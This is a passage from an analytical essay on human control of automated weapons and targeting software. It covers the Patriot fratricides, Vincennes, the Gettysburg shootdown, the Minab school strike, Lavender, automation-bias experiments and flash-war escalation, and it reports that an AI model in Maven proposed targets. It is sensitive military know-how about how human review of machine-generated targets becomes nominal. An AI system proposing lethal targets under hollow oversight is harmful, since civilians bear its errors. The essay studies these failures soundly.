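On 2 April, interference between radars caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a Navy F-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White.

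Other accounts give the operators a more active part. A 2019 CNA analysis, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation also attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. These accounts may concern different people in the same chain of events, but in either case nobody gave the track the second check that the standby rule was supposed to provide.

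An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The standby rule was also a poor form of control because it made preparing to fire and authorising the shot the same action, and relied on people under pressure to remember that.

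### What changed after 2003

Patriot did well at its main job in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month of fighting, and Patriot mistakenly shot down about one in 20,000. But those two shootdowns were among only 11 Patriot engagements, and the other nine were against real missiles. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, a better shared picture of the airspace, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to an IFF system that had already performed badly in many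 exercises.

The mistakes also made Patriot less useful. The Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A commander who loses confidence in an automatic system may restrict it too tightly for it to respond in time.

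The US Army later tied the firing mode to the type of target. According to the manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic.

This rule makes sense but works only if the software classifies the target correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F-18's track as a ballistic missile. Under the later rule, crews would typically have handled both in automatic mode. Manual mode mainly protects an aircraft that the software recognises as an aircraft but cannot identify as friendly. To prevent another case like the Tornado, the Army also needed narrower classification criteria, and the RAF needed working IFF. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off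 and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

### Training people to watch

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. People find it hard to pay close attention when nothing unusual happens for hours. They also lose skills they don't practise, so they are slow to notice a fault and take over. A system that has worked correctly for months gives them less reason to check it.

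Automation can increase the amount of training a crew needs. An operator who is supposed to overrule the software must know how it classifies targets and where it tends to go wrong, as well as the procedure for using it. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of "rote drills" that got crews certified quickly. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated, whatever the rules require. He thinks crews should practise on difficult cases until they know when to trust the system and when to question it.

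The Army improved the training. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about its classifications. But as of 2017 the courses were not much longer, and the Army still routinely transferred people before they became proficient. Similar mistakes continued to occur in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

Hawley's evidence comes from long experience and accident investigations, not from trials comparing well-trained and badly trained crews, so it can't measure the benefit of better training. His warning does carry weight because he wrote it in 1992, 11 years before the war. A senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

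### When people misread the data

Over-reliance on automation doesn't explain why the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings on channels that the pilot was probably not listening to. The captain decided to fire at 10:51.

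The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending, partly because of the poor altitude display described earlier and partly because the aircraft's track number had changed. Aegis had first called the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131 to match the number used by another ship, the USS *Sides*. The captain didn't know about the switch. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have seen data for a descending aircraft. The officer responsible for air defence could have caught the mistake by checking the display but did not.

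The captain of the *Sides*, which had no Aegis system, had access to the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The crews and their circumstances probably explain the difference, since the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle and its crew had no combat experience with Aegis.

Holding fire could also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate's captain had watched the aircraft approach and decided not to shoot. The Navy then gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. This made a similar attack less likely, but made it easier to mistake an airliner for an attacker.

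Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone. The Pentagon's investigators found that it had worked as designed but couldn't determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so people had to make that judgement. The case does show that the value of an approval requirement is limited by the quality of the information that reaches the approver. Afterwards, the Navy ran a seven-year research programme and redesigned parts of the display.

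### What these failures have in common

Bode and Watts also examine two later airliner losses. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. It is unknown whether they used an automatic mode.

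In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. By the Iranian commander's account, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The operator tried to ask headquarters for permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had only about ten seconds to decide. The crew fired two missiles. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them.

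The Iranian case shows a weakness of any rule that requires permission from higher command before firing. If the crew can't get an answer, someone still has to decide whether to fire or hold fire without one, and a frightened crew may fire.

Across these cases, Bode and Watts find that crews had too little time and inadequate training, understood the system and its surroundings poorly, and were under the pressure of a high alert. They conclude that human control over such systems has often become "meaningless". This is too strong as a general conclusion, because they chose cases that had gone wrong and did not compare them with engagements in which crews correctly fired or held back. Their list is still useful to a commander, especially the point about what crews knew of their surroundings. In the Tornado, Buk and Tor cases, the firing crews all lacked full information about what else was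 in the sky. Extra time alone would not solve this, since the captain of the *Vincennes* had about four minutes and still made the wrong decision.

Teaching operators to trust automation less isn't a general remedy. Scepticism might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to what their system showed.

### The Red Sea and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

The same problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an American carrier group against missiles and drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain fired an interceptor at each. One destroyed a jet after its aviators had ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at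 it.

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was down that night. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. Investigators blamed both the equipment and the captain's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent".

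The investigation, published in December 2025, also shows how slow people can be to stop an attack. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. A veto that slow would have been of little use, because a system firing automatically once a minute could have attacked several more aircraft in the meantime.

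The Navy found that the IFF software fault affected other ships too. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives.

Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 appear to have involved fighter aircraft rather than surface-based defences. On 2 March, early in the US war against Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. In June, Iranian pilots claimed that their own attack on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). On 4 December, a US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another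 American aircraft, Central Command told CBS News. These incidents are further evidence that friendly fire can occur even when a pilot decides whether to shoot. Too little about them is public to draw conclusions about automatic firing.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine has developed interceptor drones to counter mass attacks by cheap drones. One, the Octopus, is meant to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how many drones the Octopus destroys or how often it picks the wrong target.

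A mistake by an interceptor drone would usually do less harm than one by a Patriot battery. The friendly object it is most likely to hit is another drone, which Ukraine can replace. Ukraine has also kept its airspace closed to civil flights since Russia's invasion in 2022, so there should be no airliners overhead. But a propeller-driven attack drone flies at roughly the speed of a light aircraft, so it is harder to identify by speed and path than a ballistic missile is. If Ukraine sends helicopters or light aircraft to hunt drones in the same area, it needs to keep the interceptors away from them.

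The same interceptor would need tighter control around a working airport in peacetime, where far more of the objects it detected would be harmless and a mistake could kill hundreds of people.

### Switching modes as the threat changes

The earlier calculations favoured automatic mode in a missile raid, when nearly every target is real, and approval for each shot in a crisis with airliners overhead. The two situations can occur together. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle when the airliner took off, Iran was expecting cruise missiles while passenger flights were leaving Tehran, and the jets that the *Gettysburg* fired on were returning to their carrier during a Houthi attack. Crews can do better by setting the mode separately for each type of target, as in the US Army's manual, and probably for each part of the sky, than by using a single mode for the whole battery. A battery might fire automatically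 at anything falling like a ballistic missile, require approval for anything flying like an aircraft, and never fire into a corridor reserved for returning jets without a separate order.

More settings also give the crew more to remember. The tactical director's order destroyed the F-18 because it had a different effect in automatic mode. Operators need a display that clearly shows what will happen if they make a launcher ready. They also need practice changing modes under pressure.

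Authorities can also reduce the danger by closing airspace to airliners. In the four weeks before the loss of Flight 17, more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down over the region, yet the airspace remained open to airliners. Closing it would have protected the passengers even if the missile crew misjudged its target.

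## Finding the right target on land and at sea

A ballistic missile is recognizable by its speed and path, but targets on the ground are often hidden or disguised. Crews park tanks in barns and under nets, fighters wear civilian clothes, and both armies in Ukraine drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A weapon with long range and a good warhead is of little use if its software can't pick out the target.

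Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". The newspaper also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the US military's main targeting software. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed, but an enemy who knows that the software performs poorly in fog can wait for foggy weather before acting.

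### Why the surroundings matter

The same targeting software can be much less reliable where civilian vehicles greatly outnumber tanks. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks (both figures are invented). In a desert with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, it will flag an average of nine tanks and half a civilian vehicle, so about 95 per cent of its targets are valid. In a valley with ten tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will flag an average of nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets are wrong.

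In the earlier strike model, hitting a wrong target does five times as much harm as hitting a right one does good. By that measure, letting the weapon fire unsupervised gains about 0.7 per target in the desert and loses about 2.2 per target in the valley. Engineers can make the software more cautious so that it flags fewer civilian vehicles, but it will then miss more camouflaged tanks.

A commander can avoid some of this problem by choosing the area the weapons attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that Kokhanovskyy, who described the test of ten autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, said they could be launched in the knowledge that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. In effect, the people who selected the area had done most of the work of identifying targets. This works only as long as everyone in the area is an enemy.

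### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries makes two loitering munitions that differ mainly in what an operator can do after launch. The Harpy hunts radars by itself. The Harop carries a camera and a two-way data link, so an operator can look at a target, choose it, and steer the attack. If the operator calls off the attack, the munition goes back to circling.

The Harpy can manage without an operator because it targets air-defence radars, which emit a characteristic signal and which civilians seldom own. The signal reveals the type of radar but not always whose it is, which is a serious problem when both sides use the same model. A crew can also switch off its radar, leaving the Harpy with nothing to home in on. That may still help the attacker, because a radar that is switched off can't guide missiles at aircraft.

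The Harop's operator can attack targets that transmit nothing, such as a missile launcher, a command post or a truck. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian air defences in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. In 2016 an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven people. A Harpy could not have made that attack. Operator control greatly increases the number of targets the weapon can be used against in this case, although it is usually presented as a restraint.

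However, the Harop needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and an operator who keeps watching for hours. An air force facing many active radars behind heavy jamming might reasonably prefer the Harpy, but it would want the Harop for almost any other target.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile for attacking Soviet warships far over the horizon. Operators could not correct the missile in flight. It flew to the area where the target was expected to be, searched with its radar seeker, and attacked a ship that matched the target.

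An anti-ship missile with a range of roughly 460 kilometres and a speed of about 880 km/h could be in flight for about half an hour. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 2,600 square kilometres. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle is four times as large. The missile might home in on any merchant ship inside the circle instead.

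The Navy had withdrawn the missile by the mid-1990s, only partly because of this doubt about the target, which writers on autonomous weapons often cite as the reason. The Navy knew about the problem when it bought the missile and accepted it for about a decade. Its needs changed after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no rival had a large fleet on the open ocean and the 1991 Gulf War had created demand for Tomahawks that hit targets on land.

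The two explanations are connected. In a war between the American and Soviet fleets in mid-Atlantic, a large ship in the search area would have had a fair chance of being Soviet. In the Persian Gulf or the Adriatic, it was more likely to be a tanker or a ferry. The Navy could trust the same seeker much less because it now expected to fight in busier waters, for smaller stakes.

The Navy has since returned to the idea with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which combines a seeker for moving ships with a two-way link. Operators can send the missile a newer target position during flight, which shrinks the area it must search.

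### Ramos's case for human judgment

Identifying targets is hardest for infantry fighting at close range. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to shoot, but their fire hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

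Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes from this that armies should not let machines make such decisions. He accepts that software which combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to removing the person. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels with patterns learned from earlier examples. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not turn this comparison into judgment.

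Ramos's own case fits the argument poorly, because human control did not prevent the accident. He was an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and working radios, and he had complete control over the decision. But all the reports agreed, so he had no grounds to refuse. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Fairer comparisons are a tired platoon under fire and the record of misidentification by US forces in Afghanistan.

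The agreement between his sources may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. The intercepts had led everyone to expect enemy fighters nearby, which could have influenced how the snipers and machine-gunners interpreted the movement they saw. Software given the same intercepts and images might have made the same mistake, but it might have caught it if it also had the positions of the other two Ranger platoons on the ridge.

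Ramos has a stronger argument about intent. Unlike a rifle, which looks much the same in any war, hostile intent has no fixed appearance, and an enemy can copy whatever the software treats as harmless. That is a good reason to expect software to perform worse in a street than its test scores suggest, but it does not prove his claim that software "structurally cannot" do the job. Finding out whether it makes more mistakes than soldiers would take trials in which both judge the same scenes under the same time pressure, with friendly troops mixed in. Until somebody runs such trials and the software outperforms the soldiers, a commander has little reason to let it choose human targets at close range.

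### Open sea and high altitude

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean, at high altitude and in structured airspace. Sensors have fewer objects to sort through there, and those objects stand out. Ships and aircraft also follow routes, and many broadcast their identity. Software usually has to choose among only a few classes of large machine, which it does better than judging what a person is about to do.

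But an uncluttered background mainly makes an object easier to detect, and the weapon also has to identify whose it is. Iran Air Flight 655 was easy to see on radar, but the *Vincennes* crew mistook it for a fighter. The anti-ship Tomahawk would have had little trouble finding a large ship on an empty sea, but it had difficulty telling whether that was the right ship.

The sea is therefore a good place for preset control when merchant traffic is sparse and the navy knows where its own ships are. Near a coast, where there are fishing boats, ferries and neutral tankers, the proportion of civilian traffic begins to resemble that in the valley with 200 civilian vehicles. Similarly, at high altitude, a closed war zone suits an autonomous weapon much better than an airliner route does, even if the sky looks equally empty on the screen.

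### Twelve thousand targets a week

Software also helps people find targets, and it can propose them faster than anyone can examine them. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to strike with scarce munitions.

How long they have depends on how many of them there are. Suppose each reviewer spends 42 hours a week on nothing but checking:

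| Reviewers | Hours of review a week | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one on duty at all times) | 168 | 50 seconds |
| 20 | 840 | 4 minutes 12 seconds |
| 100 | 4,200 | 21 minutes |

Having two people check each target independently halves these times. A rush of targets also shortens them. If half of the week's targets appear in two days, a staff of 20 on its normal rota has less than two and a half minutes for each.

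Four minutes is enough time to compare a new image with an old one and look up where friendly units are, but not to learn who lives in a house. Even 21 minutes doesn't guarantee a correct identification, since the drone crew at Uruzgan had hours and still misidentified the vehicles.

The arithmetic overstates the problem in Ukraine in one respect, because a central staff doesn't have to check every target. Ukraine's confirmed drone hits averaged nearly 16,000 a week in 2025, but in most drone attacks a pilot looks at the target on a screen before striking it, so the work is spread over a very large number of people. No pilot checks the target of a long-range missile aimed at coordinates, so the staff check may be the only one.

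A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that someone reviewing AI-generated targets can notice a proposal that looks absurd and make corrections that may help improve the software. However, they can't verify the reasoning behind each proposal, because they can't go through all the intercepts, images and movement records it draws on. The article presents this as a dilemma, since the software is pointless if the reviewer has to repeat its work, but the review serves no purpose if they don't.

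A reviewer can check something the software didn't use, such as this morning's satellite image or a call to the unit nearest the target, without repeating the analysis, so the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. But the article is right that a reviewer who signs in a hurry adds the delay of human review while leaving the risk of having none, much like the operator in the earlier model who approves everything. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

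### Experiments on automation bias

The largest experiment on this problem in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a choice, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers see who deferred to the machine and who resisted it.

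People's deference to AI varied with their knowledge of it. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, people's self-confidence and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected the answers.

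An army that gives its operators a one-day course might therefore leave them at the worst point on the curve. That is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, and probably in other ways, rather than assigning them different amounts of training. The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer.

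A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick shows that a second source of information isn't enough if people stop looking at it. Students performed a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, although the instruments showed them plainly. They also followed wrong advice from the aid that the instruments contradicted.

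Research on serving officers has concentrated on whether they trust AI rather than how often they accept its mistakes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and found that their trust depended on factors such as a system's effectiveness and the oversight it was subject to. This is mildly reassuring, but an officer who says they want oversight may still approve a bad target when tired. The drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell did measure behaviour, but with too few officers to settle the question. The public evidence doesn't support any percentage for how often trained officers accept a wrong AI-generated target.

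### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later 156.

There is strong evidence that American missiles hit the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The investigation found that officers at Central Command had derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The newspaper also verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the Iranian naval base beside the school. As of July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

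Accounts of why nobody corrected the data come from unnamed sources and leaks, so they are less certain. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a system that wasn't connected to the one the planners used. The accounts could both be true, since planners would have needed the note to learn what had changed even if they had heeded the alerts that their information was old.

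It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the school strike. Senior officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that software proposed the school as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with only the old file would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

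The haste may have had more to do with it than the software. A planner who has to clear hundreds of targets before the first night of a war will be tempted to dismiss a warning that a file is old, whether a person or software put the target on the list. But no published finding establishes how long anyone spent on this target.

The ability to abort the missiles in flight would probably not have saved the school, because someone would first have had to realise that it was a school. The time to find out was before launch. The building wasn't going to move, so checking it again would have done the operation little harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping the civilian presence around targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost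 certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year, though they did not show that it would have caught this error.

The armed forces were slow to learn from the strike as well. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week, but that leaders never ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, so commanders still striking Iran could not use them to avoid similar mistakes. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the investigation's findings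 until after the midterm elections.

### Target approval in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that an internal check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that the person was a man.

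If those figures are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. They also imply that the list included some 3,700 people by mistake, and confirming each target's sex would have caught hardly any of those errors.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It has acknowledged using software to help produce targets, but it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The approval records aren't public, so outsiders can't test either version. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because they are specific and broadly consistent, but they are still allegations, and 20 seconds may not have been typical of every unit or period.

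### What makes a check real

A reviewer needs enough time even at the busiest moments. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine proposes capping the number of priority alerts that any one person receives. The cap works only if someone has also decided what happens to the alerts above it. If strikes on unreviewed targets go ahead anyway, the army has a veto design, even if its manual calls it something else. Review of a fixed target such as a warehouse can usually wait another day with little harm, so staff should keep their fastest reviewers for urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to drive off.

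The reviewer also needs information that could show the proposal is wrong. At Minab that would have been a current image, and on Ramos's ridge it would have been a reliable plot of the other platoons. A second opinion based on the same old file adds very little. It also helps if reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the software's, at least for a sample of targets, since the students in the 1999 experiment stopped consulting good instruments once they had an aid.

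Reviewers must be competent to refuse a target and free to do so. Microsoft once employed American "digital escorts" to approve changes that engineers in China made to US government systems. As The Cipher Brief recounts, the escorts often didn't understand the code, so their authority to reject it meant little. Officers who do understand a target may still approve it if each refusal brings an angry call from a commander who wants more strikes. One remedy is to block a strike when the target's file has expired, so that whoever wants to go ahead must first update it. With the alerts at Minab, the extra work reportedly fell to whoever wanted to stop.

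Finally, the army should record each refusal, the reason for it and what the target turned out to be. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning, but good software should also get high approval rates. If 99 per cent of its proposals are valid, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, and so will one who doesn't check. To tell the two apart, the army could mix in some targets that it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard that keeps them from ever reaching a weapon. Adding 100 of these to a week's 12,000 would increase the workload by less than 1 per cent. A staff that catches 80 per cent of wrong targets would usually reject between 72 and 88 of them. Rejecting only ten would indicate that the staff was approving targets with little or no review.

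## Escalation, deterrence and the ability to stop

A strike on a correctly identified target can still widen a war that neither government wants to widen. Governments in a crisis use force partly to influence each other, so they need to be able to hold some force back and to stop using it. Operator control helps them do both, though a leader may sometimes gain by giving up that control.

### Limits and signals

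China once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China gave it back, blaming someone junior who had acted without authorisation. Scharre recounted this in a talk at the Carnegie Council and asked whether an uncrewed ship should be able to defend itself when the enemy has jammed its link. A navy has reason to want that, since nobody is on board to fight off a boarding party, but software that opened fire on the Chinese sailors would have turned a theft that diplomats could settle into a shooting.

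Some threats work only if the weapon doesn't fire. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, quotes a player whose team wanted to respond to an attack by showing that it controlled the air near an enemy surface-to-air missile (SAM) site: "Don't destroy the SAM, but signal that we can." This requires aircraft that can hit the site but will reliably hold fire until ordered to attack. If one attacks without orders, the threat is gone and the enemy has a reason to retaliate.

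The other side also has to interpret the signal correctly. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, predicts that machines will be worse than people at this, especially when the signal is meant to reduce tension. A warship may turn away to reduce tension or to reach a better firing position. Software built to detect attacks may have no category for the first possibility.

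Human control doesn't guarantee restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, which nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences. Moscow was trying to limit a confrontation with forces it didn't fully control, the same problem it would have had with an automatic battery.

### Ceasefires and recall

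Suppose two governments agree at eight in the morning to stop fighting at noon. Pilots can fly their drones until the last minute. If an army can't recall its Harpys, which can search for up to two and a half hours, it has to stop launching them by about 9.30. Scharre's hypothetical radar-hunting drone, with 24 hours of endurance, would have to take off by noon the day before, 20 hours before the governments reached their agreement.

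Without recall, then, an army can't completely stop attacking until the last weapon it launched runs out of fuel or reaches a preset time limit. A shorter limit makes a ceasefire easier to keep but gives the weapon less time to find a target. The army could warn the enemy that some munitions are still in the air, but the enemy would have to trust the warning, because it couldn't tell a strike by a munition launched before the ceasefire from a deliberate violation.

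A government that wants a ceasefire to hold has a reason to let the other side's recall orders through, rather than jam them as it would in battle. The two sides could agree to leave a frequency clear. Each army would then need to be sure that the enemy couldn't forge the orders, or a fake one might recall its swarm while the fighting continued.

A short pause for talks is harder to arrange than a lasting ceasefire, because a weapon with a day's endurance can't be held to a six-hour pause unless its operators can contact it. A pause can also sacrifice some weapons but not others, since a reusable drone can land and take off again, while a one-way munition already in the air is usually lost even if it doesn't attack.

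### How a flash war could start

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could start or widen a war before any leader decided to. A communications link can add a few seconds of delay and human deliberation can add minutes, so, they argue, weapons that react by themselves may beat weapons that wait for an operator. A government that fears this may delegate the decision to fire even if it would prefer not to. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate such authority only where events move faster than human reactions, but conceded that a less cautious rival might force it to reconsider.

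A political crisis could bring two opposing drone swarms close together. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that hesitates may be destroyed before it can fire. If one swarm fires because its sensors mistake sun glint for a rocket flame, or because one of its drones malfunctions, the other fires back, which gives the first real grounds to keep firing. Nobody could have tested this encounter beforehand, because neither army would have given the other its software.

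The exchange grows faster the more strongly each side replies. Suppose side A fires *a* shots for every shot it receives, and side B fires *b*. Each round of reply and counter-reply multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 2 and each reply takes ten seconds, one mistaken shot by A leads to a volley of 1,024 shots after 100 seconds, provided the ammunition lasts. If A's software instead fires one shot for every four it receives, while B still fires two for every one, *a* × *b* falls to 0.5 and the exchange dies out after about six shots on average.

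Based on these invented numbers, one side may be able to prevent a runaway exchange without the other's agreement. But if the attack was real, A might lose the swarm because it held back.

Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to encourage deliberate attacks. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to defend against when they come from many directions at once. Whoever struck first would have an advantage, so a government that expected war might attack first. Its ability to recall its swarm would do little to reassure an enemy who feared such an attack.

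### Where the stock-market comparison breaks down

Altmann and Sauer draw their evidence for runaway exchanges from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Trading software played an essential part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes and recovered it in less than an hour.

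Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no outside authority can pause fighting between two countries. Military damage, such as a sunken ship, is also harder to undo than the damage in the commercial cases, where nobody bought the textbook and share prices recovered.

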